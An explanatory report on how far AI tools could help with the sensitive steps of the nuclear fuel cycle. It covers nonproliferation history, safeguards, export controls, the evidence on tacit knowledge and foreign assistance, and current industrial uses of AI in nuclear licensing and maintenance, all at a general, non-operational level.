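# AI assistance in the nuclear fuel cycle and the control of proliferation-sensitive information

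## The nuclear fuel cycle and why knowledge of it is dual-use

The nuclear fuel cycle is the series of industrial steps that turns uranium ore into reactor fuel and deals with that fuel after use. Two of the steps, enrichment and reprocessing, can also produce the nuclear material needed for a weapon. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing chemically separates plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. In its primer *Nuclear 101*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group in Washington, describes the materials, technology and expertise of the cycle as "inherently dual-use", meaning that they serve both power stations and weapons. NTI also says that some countries try to hide a weapons effort behind a civil one.

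Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, might supply some of this expertise because they learn from very large collections of text, including much open scientific and engineering literature. Arms-control specialists and AI companies have begun to ask how far such a model could help someone carry out the sensitive steps, and which controls on information could reduce that help. These questions have had less attention than similar ones in biology and chemistry. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025), a report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, suggests this is partly because progress seems to require nuclear expertise and access to classified information, and few people in AI have either. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) found little systematic research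 on whether language models could assist proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons, or the means to make them, to more states or groups.

### From ore to used fuel

Natural uranium consists mainly of two isotopes, variants of the element that differ slightly in mass. More than 99 percent is uranium-238 and about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, according to the US Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). Of the two, only uranium-235 is fissile, meaning it can sustain a chain reaction in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further atoms. This reaction releases energy slowly in a reactor and all at once in a bomb.

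The fuel cycle begins with mining and milling, which turn uranium-bearing rock into a concentrated powder called yellowcake and leave nearly all of the rock behind as waste. Many mines now dissolve the uranium underground and pump it to the surface instead of digging. According to Maden's *A guide*, written for the industry's news service World Nuclear News, more than a dozen countries produce uranium, with about two thirds of world output coming from Kazakhstan, Canada and Australia.

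Conversion chemically turns the uranium into a compound that becomes a gas when heated, which is the form an enrichment plant needs. Only Canada, China, France, Russia and the United States have commercial conversion plants.

An enrichment plant separates uranium hexafluoride gas into two streams, one richer in uranium-235 and one poorer. Ordinary power reactors typically need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235 to sustain a chain reaction, according to the US Department of Energy. Some reactors, such as the Canadian-designed Candu, run on natural, unenriched uranium. Several designs now in development need fuel above 5 percent but no higher than 20. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 differ so little in mass that separating them is slow and exacting, and all commercial plants do it with gas centrifuges, which spin the gas at very high speed.

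A fuel fabrication plant turns the enriched uranium into ceramic pellets and seals them in metal rods. It then bundles the rods into assemblies, each built for a particular type of reactor. The assemblies spend about three years in the reactor, where their heat makes steam that drives a turbine. During that time, some of the uranium turns into plutonium, which occurs in nature only in trace amounts.

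What happens to used nuclear fuel depends on national policy. Every operator first stores the fuel, which is hot and highly radioactive. In an "open" cycle, the country then treats it as waste and plans for permanent disposal. In a "closed" cycle, the country sends it to a reprocessing plant, which separates it into uranium, plutonium and waste. The civil argument for reprocessing is that it saves material. According to the US Department of Energy, more than 90 percent of the fuel's potential energy remains after five years in a reactor. *Introduction to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, describes how the recovered plutonium can be mixed with uranium to make new fuel. France recycles its fuel this way, but the United States currently does not.

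Few countries do all of this at home. In Maden's example, uranium from an Australian mine may go to Canada for conversion, to Britain for enrichment and to Sweden for fabrication before reaching a reactor in South Africa. A country can therefore run nuclear power stations for decades without owning either sensitive technology, and most of what its engineers need to know has little to do with those technologies.

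### Fissile material as the bottleneck

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which in practice mostly means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2021) on the fuel cycle ranks acquiring enough of it as the most difficult step for a would-be proliferator, and NTI calls it the most significant technical hurdle. Enrichment and reprocessing therefore have a special status, because they are the only steps in the cycle that yield material that can be used directly in a weapon. *AI and atoms* (He and Degtyarev, 2023), an article on AI in nuclear material production, singles out the same two steps.

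Enrichment is sensitive because civil and military uranium differ only in how enriched they are. The usual dividing line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium is 20 percent uranium-235, and weapons programmes generally aim for 90 percent or more. Producing fuel for a power reactor already takes most of the effort needed to reach that level, because enrichment works by removing uranium-238, and most of what has to be removed is gone by then. NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) makes this point, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* adds that a country that can enrich uranium at all is often only months from having enough for a weapon. Analysts call that interval "breakout time". It covers only the production of the material, and building the weapon takes other technologies.

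Every uranium-fuelled power reactor makes plutonium, but a weapon-maker cannot use it while it is mixed with uranium and intensely radioactive waste in the used fuel. Reprocessing separates it. A country that reprocesses fuel for civil reasons therefore ends up with a stock of separated plutonium, and the risk that it will be used in weapons depends on what the country chooses to do with it and on who monitors it.

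Making fissile material is also the part of a weapons programme that outsiders are most likely to detect. Allison and Herzog point out that enrichment and reprocessing tend to need large plants or give off detectable traces, whereas the final stages of building a weapon are much harder to observe. Governments and inspectors have therefore focused on monitoring material production, both to slow proliferation and to detect it.

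The need for equipment and nuclear material limits what information can do. Someone who knows exactly how an enrichment plant works still has to build one and obtain uranium. Knowledge matters to the extent that it reduces the time, cost or number of specialists needed to build and run the plant.

### The treaty, IAEA safeguards and export controls

Nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has 191 parties. The treaty's text, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, binds states without nuclear weapons not to make or acquire them and not to seek or receive help in making them. It does not forbid those states to enrich or reprocess for peaceful purposes. Allison and Herzog count nine nuclear-armed states today and credit the wider system of treaty and monitoring with keeping the number that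 low. The treaty is in political trouble, however. In May 2026 a four-week review conference ended without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, as AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported.

The IAEA checks that states keep this promise. Article III of the treaty requires each state without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, the accounting, inspection and monitoring by which the Agency verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA describes their aim as deterrence through early detection. Its *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly cycle in which the Agency compares everything it knows about a state with what the state has declared, decides what to verify, inspects, and draws a formal conclusion. For 2025, it applied safeguards in 190 states and reached conclusions for 179, according to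 Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the Agency's annual statement. Fewer states receive the strongest conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use, because it requires an Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, which the European Union's diplomatic service delivered in June 2026, puts their number at 75.

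Iran is the most serious unresolved case. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, it held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, by the IAEA's calculation. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, Reuters, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but that Iran has not accounted for the stock or let inspectors back into the bombed sites. The Agency wrote in November 2026 that it could not conclude that Iran had diverted none of its declared material, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). The stock remains a concern even after the strikes on the plants, because most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade has already been done.

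Export controls act earlier, on the supply of equipment and know-how. The main forum is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments (48, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation) agree common guidelines and apply them through their own laws. One set of guidelines covers goods made for nuclear use, and the other covers dual-use goods, such as certain machine tools, that also have ordinary industrial uses. Suppliers have promised particular restraint over enrichment and reprocessing since the first guidelines of 1977, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The group's control lists also include "technology (including software)", so a file or a piece of advice can need a licence just as a machine can.

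### Three users of AI help

How much an AI tool could add depends on who is using it and what they already have.

A state with an existing fuel-cycle industry has plants, uranium, trained staff and years of operating records. AI might help it run those plants more cheaply or catch faults sooner. He and Degtyarev expect such gains if developers have data from the machines, which favours whoever already owns them. But political choice, treaty obligations and the prospect of discovery keep such a state from building a weapon, rather than a lack of know-how. Borrowing from the political scientist Vipin Narang, Allison and Herzog use "hedging" to describe how states build up technical capability under the legal cover of a civil programme and put off the decision about weapons.

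AI assistance could plausibly matter most to a state starting a covert programme. Such a state has territory, money and some engineers, and it can build industrial plants, but it lacks experience with the sensitive steps and cannot openly hire or train people to supply it. Allison and Herzog argue that language models may stand in for some of the missing specialists, and that states once deterred by the complexity may come to see a bomb as feasible. They also cite Montgomery, who expects states to struggle to absorb new technologies into nuclear programmes, as weak institutions have struggled with complicated hardware before. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is already everywhere, so a state will probably have people who can use it. But the disagreement depends on whether AI can supply skill at building and running a plant, which their reply leaves open.

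A non-state group, such as a terrorist organisation, is very unlikely to produce its own fissile material, with or without AI. Enrichment requires so much capital and is so strictly controlled that only a handful of companies sell it worldwide, and reprocessing plants are large industrial facilities. Either would require uranium or used fuel, a large skilled workforce and a site left undisturbed for years. Clandestine groups, unlike states, hardly ever have these. Case Lackner and Kara judge that a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond a non-state group in any case, but they do not rule out a crude device. They therefore see access to material that states have already made as the main barrier. Protecting that material depends on the physical and computer security of the sites that hold it, which is a separate field from control over knowledge of the fuel cycle.

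### Uplift and the kinds of information

Specialists use the term "uplift" for the extra ability a person or programme gains from an AI tool compared with other available sources. A chatbot that correctly explains what enrichment is for gives no uplift to a reader who could have found the same explanation on a government website, even if the exchange looks alarming. The baseline also depends on the user, since a national laboratory already has libraries, software and experienced staff, while a lone amateur has a search engine. Some of the experts whom Case Lackner and Kara consulted doubted that the newest models add much even at sifting large amounts of data, since older tools could do that as well.

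Uplift at one task can also leave the outcome unchanged. If a model halves the time an engineer spends on calculations, but the programme is waiting for equipment that no supplier will sell it, the programme will not obtain fissile material any sooner.

What a model can pass on depends on the information it can reach, which falls into three kinds. The first is public information, which is extensive, and nobody can withdraw it. It includes the order of the steps in the fuel cycle, the physics behind them, textbooks, journal articles and the documents that companies file with regulators. The concern with public material is aggregation, which means combining facts that are harmless separately into something sensitive. Experts in the Vienna discussions generally saw the speed at which AI models can do this as the primary risk to the security of nuclear sites.

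Commercially secret or export-controlled information is unclassified but not public. Enrichment companies and their suppliers hold much of it. They keep it from competitors, and governments restrict its transfer abroad to prevent proliferation. In the United States, for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refers to Department of Energy rules for transfers of "unclassified nuclear technology and assistance". Such information would normally reach a model only if someone leaked it, put it into the training data or uploaded it in the course of work.

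Classified information is information that a government legally restricts to people with a security clearance. It includes weapon design and, in several countries, important parts of enrichment technology. An AI company without cleared staff cannot tell whether its model's answers on these subjects are correct or whether they contain classified information.

The borders between these categories move as governments declassify old files and independent researchers work out what others have kept secret. Some of what the staff of a working plant know belongs to none of these categories because nobody has managed to write it down. This is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and documents do not fully convey.

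## How enrichment know-how has spread, and what information alone achieved

States have shared, sold and stolen nuclear know-how since the 1940s, so there is a long record of what programmes did with documents they could not have written themselves. This record is relevant to AI because a language model also provides most of its help as text. Documents alone seem to have helped most recipients little. Historians and political scientists disagree about why, and about how much other kinds of foreign help achieved.

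### What documents leave out

Much of the argument is about tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that it was crucial to weapons design. They contrasted it with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and send in a document or computer file, according to the definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who resumed the work would partly have to reinvent them.

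The concept of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for the CIA's journal, illustrates it with the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the machine, yet laboratories elsewhere often could not build one without hiring one of Lawrence's students.

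Dennis finds the same pattern in nuclear programmes. The Soviet Union had documents from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied on the wartime American bomb project, but it still had to build an entire nuclear industry and work out for itself the processes and practices that the Americans had already developed. That took four years, slightly longer than the American project. In 1952 the United States set up a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, whose designers could read everything that the first, Los Alamos, had written down. Their first two tests failed, but the failures don't cleanly show the limits of documents, because the designers were deliberately trying to build something different from the Los Alamos weapons.

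Most of these examples concern the weapon more than the fuel cycle, and none of them shows that a lack of tacit knowledge stops a programme. Dennis thinks this lack is a "show slower" that does not stop a programme but makes it fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer.

Tacit knowledge also does not stay tacit for ever. Dennis describes how each laboratory using PCR, a technique for copying DNA, at first depended on one technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, so users now need only learn how to run it. A similar change in ordinary engineering could make enrichment easier than it was for the pioneers.

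### Montgomery's four stages

In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery treats tacit knowledge as one obstacle among many. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages, each with its own limits.

| Stage | What happens | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | New users gain access to the technology | Export controls, computer security, sabotage, monitoring, regulation |
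| Adoption | The users put it into production or wide use | Missing tacit knowledge, the complexity of the technology, a poor fit with local organisations, too little money or institutional maturity to absorb it |
| Integration | The users change their existing systems to incorporate it | The complexity of the whole programme, poor governance, weak motivation, no domestic manufacturing |
| Stabilization | Other states try to contain or reverse the effects | Norms, confidence-building measures, arms control, ways for states to show that their use is civil |

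A theft or a leak only spreads information. Putting a borrowed design to use is harder because the design is based on conditions where it was developed, such as which factories are nearby and how many trained engineers are available. Montgomery argues that where those conditions don't hold, the design may not speed up the programme and can even slow it down.

Integration can fail even after engineers have mastered the technology, because a nuclear weapons programme is a network of interdependent sites and organisations. A programme built around one way of making fissile material may be hard to convert to another. States may also lack a clear reason to continue, which Montgomery suggests is partly why Sweden, Switzerland and Japan explored nuclear weapons but went no further.

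The obstacles also make one another worse. An export control, for example, does the most damage to a programme that cannot make the missing part at home.

### The Khan network

Montgomery tests this scheme on the case where the spread of technology seems most likely to succeed. A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist, stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment consortium, and later ran a supply network that helped Iran, Libya and North Korea. The usual account is that Khan sped up proliferation by selling a shortcut.

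The plans were a poor shortcut. Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan took it, and the documents were incomplete and partly inaccurate. They also did not explain the designers' choices, which an engineer needs to understand before changing anything. Pakistan's industry could not make everything the plans called for, so the programme came to depend on foreign suppliers, which left it vulnerable. Pakistan also had to redo much of its planning when it dropped another enrichment effort in favour of Khan's plans.

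Montgomery cites an estimate by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that the design Pakistan eventually used took six years to complete. Programmes that developed their own designs took an average of two years. Montgomery also blames competition between Pakistan's enrichment and plutonium programmes and a lack of oversight of Khan, so the stolen documents cannot account for the whole difference. But nothing in these figures suggests that the documents saved time.

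Libya and Iran faced the same difficulties from a weaker starting position. Khan himself said that they lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how. Their purchases included incomplete plans and used or broken parts, and both countries were slow to start making parts themselves. Libya may also have wanted the programme largely as a bargaining chip. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the complete production system that Khan apparently promised. If it had arrived, Libya would have depended on its supplier for every skill needed to run it.

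The network also exposed its customers, because they were all buying the same parts. Intelligence agencies that learned to recognise one customer's orders could recognise the others'. By 2000 American and British intelligence knew that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. In 2003 they tracked a cargo from the factory before the ship carrying it, the *BBC China*, was intercepted. The discovery exposed parts of the customers' plans as well as Pakistan's, and governments tightened export controls in response. Knowledge of the equipment later helped saboteurs attack Iran's enrichment programme with malicious software called Stuxnet.

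North Korea fits this account less well. It quickly began making its own centrifuge parts, probably by 2009, and Montgomery accepts that this has enlarged its stockpile. But he points out that the country's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not bring that test forward by much, if at all.

Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, a success for nonproliferation. That conclusion depends on the period assessed. Pakistan acquired nuclear weapons. Iran's programme was slow for decades, but by June 2025 it had produced the stock of 60 percent enriched uranium that inspectors still cannot account for. This history is better evidence that stolen plans take a long time to use than that they are useless.

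### States that developed centrifuges themselves

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp, whose estimate Montgomery uses, draws a less reassuring lesson from the same history. He argues that nearly all states could now build the basic centrifuge, a 1960s technology, without foreign help or materials that export controls could withhold. He supports this with the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and with once-secret studies by the American and British governments. The research also included talks with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview with Kemp.

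On this account, technology was once a barrier, but it faded in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering caught up with the centrifuge, which had changed little. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Kemp thinks many or most of today's developing countries could muster those resources.

If Kemp is right, keeping documents and equipment from a competent and determined state achieves little. He would put more effort into reducing states' desire for nuclear weapons, by lessening the threats they face and strengthening the norm against acquiring them. He told MIT News that most countries that developed centrifuges independently have not gone on to build a bomb.

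Kemp's argument is compatible with the view that stolen plans did little for Pakistan, but harder to reconcile with the idea that tacit knowledge is a lasting barrier, because engineers in many countries evidently learned what they needed by building and testing machines themselves. Kemp does accept that a state must know how to run a research and development programme. He says Libya, and possibly Iraq, did not, and accepts that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. The controls he criticises may therefore still work against the worst-run programmes.

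LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a response to Kemp, says that the question has divided the American nuclear community since 1945 and that one article is unlikely to resolve it.

### What foreign assistance added

Others think outside help has mattered a great deal. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) collected data on every state from 1945 to 2000 and asked whether "sensitive nuclear assistance" made a state more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He counted three kinds of assistance: help designing and building a weapon, help constructing enrichment or reprocessing plants, and the supply of significant amounts of weapons-grade material. He did not count research reactors, power reactors or scientific exchanges.

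Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how a factor changes the chance of an event at any given time among cases where it has not yet happened. Sensitive assistance raised a state's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by 711 percent, to about eight times that of an otherwise similar state. Among states that already had a weapons programme, assistance made the risk a little over four times as high.

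States that receive such help might differ from the rest in other ways, so Kroenig also compared recipients with the most similar non-recipients. This raised the estimated increase to more than 1,200 percent.

The assistance behind these numbers included much more than documents. France built a reactor and a reprocessing plant for Israel and trained Israeli scientists. The Soviet Union sent China key components for enrichment and reprocessing plants and trained the technicians. China later supplied enrichment technology to Pakistan, and Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully operational. Kroenig counts tacit knowledge among the benefits of such assistance, so his result is consistent with Dennis's view that know-how is best transferred by people.

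Kroenig and Dennis disagree about how much Chinese help mattered to Pakistan's bomb. Kroenig reports a belief that Pakistan would have had great difficulty building it without a Chinese weapon design, while Dennis judges that the Chinese blueprints and enriched uranium had minimal effect on how quickly Pakistan built it. Kroenig's statistics cannot settle this, because they record only whether a state received sensitive assistance, not whether that assistance was a set of drawings or a plant with its staff.

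Domestic industry had an even larger effect than assistance. Kroenig's threshold was domestic steel production and more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity-generating capacity. The risk of acquiring nuclear weapons was about thirty times as high for states that met this threshold as for similar states that did not.

All these figures rest on very few events. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig repeated the analysis without each of the three in turn, and the finding held. But eight of the twelve recipients he lists, including Japan, Brazil and Egypt, have no nuclear weapons today.

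Later work gives more reason for caution about the exact numbers. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested 31 variables from this literature and found that most did not explain existing patterns well and even fewer improved predictions. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, points out that most such studies assume the same factors led to proliferation in 2010 as in 1945, although the technology has become easier to obtain. *Supply to Deny* argues that nuclear assistance can also support global nonproliferation efforts, a role overshadowed by research on its dangers.

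### Why some programmes could not use what they had

Nuclear weapons programmes have become slower, Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, found in his book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*. This is the opposite of what would be expected if the technology had become easier to obtain. According to *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a set of reviews with a reply from Hymans, all seven states that began serious projects between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, in seven years on average. Of the ten that have tried since 1970, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea had succeeded when the book appeared, and the average had risen to seventeen years.

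Hymans blames management above all. In his view, nuclear projects go well when scientists and engineers have ample resources, control their own work and feel committed to the goal. This is more likely in states where rules and professional bodies restrain the leader than in states where power depends on personal ties to the ruler. Most of the recent attempts came from the second kind of state. Hymans told The Diplomat (2012) that export controls and inspections have also contributed to the slowdown in recent years, but that its main cause lies inside the states.

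His reviewers accepted that management matters but questioned how much it explains. Matthew Fuhrmann observed that the Soviet Union and Mao's China both succeeded quickly under the kind of regime Hymans expects to fail. Gaurav Kampani argued that Saddam Hussein left Iraq's nuclear scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987 and that they still achieved little. Kampani put more weight on Iraq's shortage of skilled staff, its weak industry and the lead scientist's own authoritarian style.

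Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies that exceptional people can overcome. His main example is Nie Rongzhen, the general who protected China's nuclear scientists from political interference. A review published by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) also contrasts Nie's freedom to manage with the mismanaged projects in the book.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, studied Iraq and Libya through archives and fieldwork. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, published by War on the Rocks, she describes Libyan scientists who often did not come to work and whom the regime could not easily dismiss because it had so few. Libya hired foreigners, some of whom went on strike. It also spent enormous sums on equipment, but some of it broke and nobody could repair it, and some stayed in its packaging because staff feared the unsteady electricity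 supply would ruin it. Libyan scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s with no results.

Iraq came much closer to having nuclear weapons. Its scientists spent days in meetings blaming one another for delays, and in 1985 they promised Saddam a breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. The programme nevertheless began to progress in the late 1980s, after a reorganisation and purchases of foreign equipment. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. This evidence suggests that poor management delays a programme that has some industry and trained staff, and can cause a programme to fail if it has almost none.

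The same difference between recipients affects how much they gain from outside help. Hymans expects well-managed projects to benefit greatly from foreign assistance and poorly managed ones to benefit far less, or even to suffer from it. Fuhrmann doubts that help often does harm, and thinks Iraq, Iran and Libya would probably have done better with more trained people. Montgomery adds that the states seeking assistance are often those least able to use it.

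Information therefore helps most when the recipient already has engineers, suppliers and an organisation able to learn from failed attempts. Even then it may save less time than expected, since Kemp's average suggests such a state can develop a centrifuge on its own in about two years. Libya lacked the people to use what it had already bought, and better drawings would not have provided them. Even if AI automated the transfer of tacit knowledge, as Allison and Herzog think it could, a state would still need factories and management.

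## What AI tools can do in fuel-cycle work, and where their help stops

Nuclear companies, laboratories and regulators took up many new AI tools in 2025 and 2026. The tools search documents, draft safety reports, inspect equipment and help manage large projects. Nearly all of them work from records the organisation already holds, and experienced staff check the results. A state starting a covert programme would have few such records or staff, so it could not expect the same benefit from these tools.

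### From single-purpose tools to general models

In 2023, He and Degtyarev sorted industrial uses of AI into three categories and asked what each could do for the production of nuclear material. In anomaly detection, an algorithm learns what normal data from a machine or computer network look like and raises an alarm when new readings differ, so staff can act before a breakdown. In automated optimization, it learns how a process's settings affect the product and corrects the ones that cause problems. Companies also use this method to design parts and plan deliveries. Automated discovery goes further, because the algorithm works out the rules of a problem and then finds its own solutions. Their examples include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They thought discovery had the most potential, but found few applications ready for nuclear use.

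*Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation* (Bajema, 2024) distinguishes predictive AI from generative AI, which produces new text, images or code. Anomaly detection and automated optimization are mostly predictive. Developers train a predictive tool for one task on carefully selected data, which its owner often keeps private. A programme without a plant therefore had little to gain from AI in 2023, because it had no data to train the tools on.

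General-purpose language models have partly removed that obstacle. They are already trained, so a user can start with a question instead of a dataset. They also do work that fits none of the three categories, such as explaining a subject, writing software or drafting a report. Many now run as agents, systems that plan a series of steps and carry them out with little supervision. But a model trained on text about a type of machine still has no measurements from the user's own machine.

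Six kinds of help matter most for fuel-cycle work.

| Kind of help | What the tool needs | What it returns | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining and combining literature | Documents, or what the model learned in training | Explanations, summaries, answers with references | Unpublished plant information and a reader who can spot errors |
| Modelling and optimisation | Tested simulation software and measurements | Predictions and suggested improvements | Experiments that confirm the predictions, and equipment that can act on them |
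| Fault detection and maintenance | Sensor or inspection records | Alarms, flagged areas, possible causes | Working equipment, spare parts and people to repair it |
| Writing software | A clear description of the task and data for testing | Programs, and links between existing programs | Reliable physical data and engineers who can judge the output |
| Drafting licensing and quality documents | Finished design and safety data | Draft text and a list of gaps | The design itself, test results and an expert who takes responsibility |
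| Planning and running a long project | Schedules, budgets, supplier and production records | Plans, warnings of delay, completed office tasks | Money, materials, suppliers, a workforce and managers with authority |

### Searching and explaining documents

In August 2026 Atomic Canyon, which develops AI for the nuclear industry, made its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) available across the US fleet of power reactors. Constellation Energy, which owns the largest share of that fleet, was already using it, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes one part of NIVA that answers plain-language questions using regulators' guides, industry standards and technical reports. Atomic Canyon trained the underlying models on 53 million pages of nuclear documents, Nuclear Engineering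 International reported, and the system can also search a plant's private servers.

The impressive figures companies give for such tools mostly measure speed. NuScale, an American reactor developer, expects AI to cut the time its staff spend searching for information by up to 80 percent, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026). That figure doesn't measure how often the answers are right. In September 2025 the industry still had no standard tests for comparing the quality of nuclear AI products, according to Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (2025). Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government nuclear energy laboratory, agreed to develop some.

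Someone outside the industry who uses a public chatbot gets less help. The model can explain published physics and combine findings from different fields, but it cannot look up a plant's procedures or operating history. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study published by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation in January 2026, Bajema and Zarka (2025) report that many of the experts they interviewed think anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions is probably unable to put the answers into practice. This seems right for an amateur, but it is less convincing for a state with competent engineers from other industries, who may need the basics of an unfamiliar field explained and then be able to apply them.

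### Licensing papers and software

The most detailed evidence that AI tools save time comes from licensing. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy (2026) announced that an AI tool from the company Everstar had turned a safety analysis for a gas-cooled reactor into sections of a commercial licence application. The tool produced 208 pages in one day, a task that would normally take a team four to six weeks, and listed missing information. *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that an expert reviewer found the result consistent with a "Revision 0 document", a first version that others will revise.

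The tool started from an existing safety analysis. It saved the weeks people would have spent converting one kind of document into another, but it did not reduce the time spent on the underlying engineering.

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a slightly harder task at INL, in which an AI tool wrote a chapter of a safety analysis directly from a project's engineering data. Specialists judged the chapter an acceptable technical first draft and expected such tools to cut the effort by about half. The draft still needed more technical precision and clearer links between its statements and their sources.

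In this trial, the laboratory's secure government cloud allowed only GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was weeks from retirement there, so a current model would probably write a better draft. But the task was fairly easy. The chapter gave a general description of a hypothetical reactor's site and plant, with an overview of the safety case. The specialists expect the method to halve the effort, but it has been tried on only one chapter.

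People who use these tools every day describe a similar division of labour. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at INL, told Cowboy State Daily (*Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, 2026) that AI gets a user "between 70 and 90% of the way" and that the expert remains responsible for the rest. Bill Gates, who founded the reactor company TerraPower, said the company uses AI to check its plans and designs and to handle permits. The American regulator has its own tool for reviewing requests to raise a reactor's power output. Nakanishi writes in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* that the tool supports professional judgment but does not replace it. Staff use it with selected documents and prepared prompts to keep the results traceable.

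A covert programme would gain little from faster licensing, since it would not apply for a licence. It would still need written procedures and quality records, because a large plant depends on many people making and operating equipment in the same way. AI could draft those too, but only after someone had settled the design and found out which procedures work.

Software is easier to transfer between organisations. Today's models can write and test substantial programs, and they let people who are not programmers build tools for their own work. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) reports that employees at Southern Nuclear, an American reactor operator, have developed AI applications for maintenance, operations and performance reviews, with thousands of documented uses. A new nuclear programme could use AI to write its data-analysis and record-keeping software, and might then need fewer programmers.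 Software that predicts how nuclear equipment or material behaves is harder to develop, because a program can run without error and still give wrong predictions, so developers need measurements to check it against.

### Modelling and maintaining equipment

At the University of Wyoming, the chemist Laura de Sousa Oliveira leads a project with INL to predict how heat moves through nuclear fuel. A Department of Energy grant of about $900,000 supports the work. A language model will link existing simulation programs, pass data between them and catch common errors, and the team hopes to need fewer costly experiments as a result. De Sousa Oliveira told Cowboy State Daily that the model will not invent new physics or methods. The project also depends on simulation software that INL has already developed and tested.

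Other modelling tools learn from operating reactors. Blue Wave AI Labs worked with Constellation and Southern Nuclear on an application that forecasts thermal limits, which keep the fuel from overheating, in boiling water reactors. The IAEA gave the three companies an innovation award for it, according to *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* in Nuclear News. The application does the kind of automated prediction He and Degtyarev described in 2023, and the companies behind it either own reactors or work closely with companies that do.

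Maintenance tools depend on existing equipment even more. When a reactor shuts down for inspection, analysts work in shifts around the clock to review the data, and they make mistakes when they are tired. A specialist at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research organisation, told EPRI Journal (2025) that analysts go through "miles of data". Slides from EPRI (2026) describe a device that processes ultrasonic inspection data on site and marks regions that deserve a closer look, leaving the decision to a human examiner. EPRI also has a generative assistant for troubleshooting. Users describe the problem and supply drawings, manufacturers' manuals and design documents, and the assistant lists evidence for and against possible explanations, with references.

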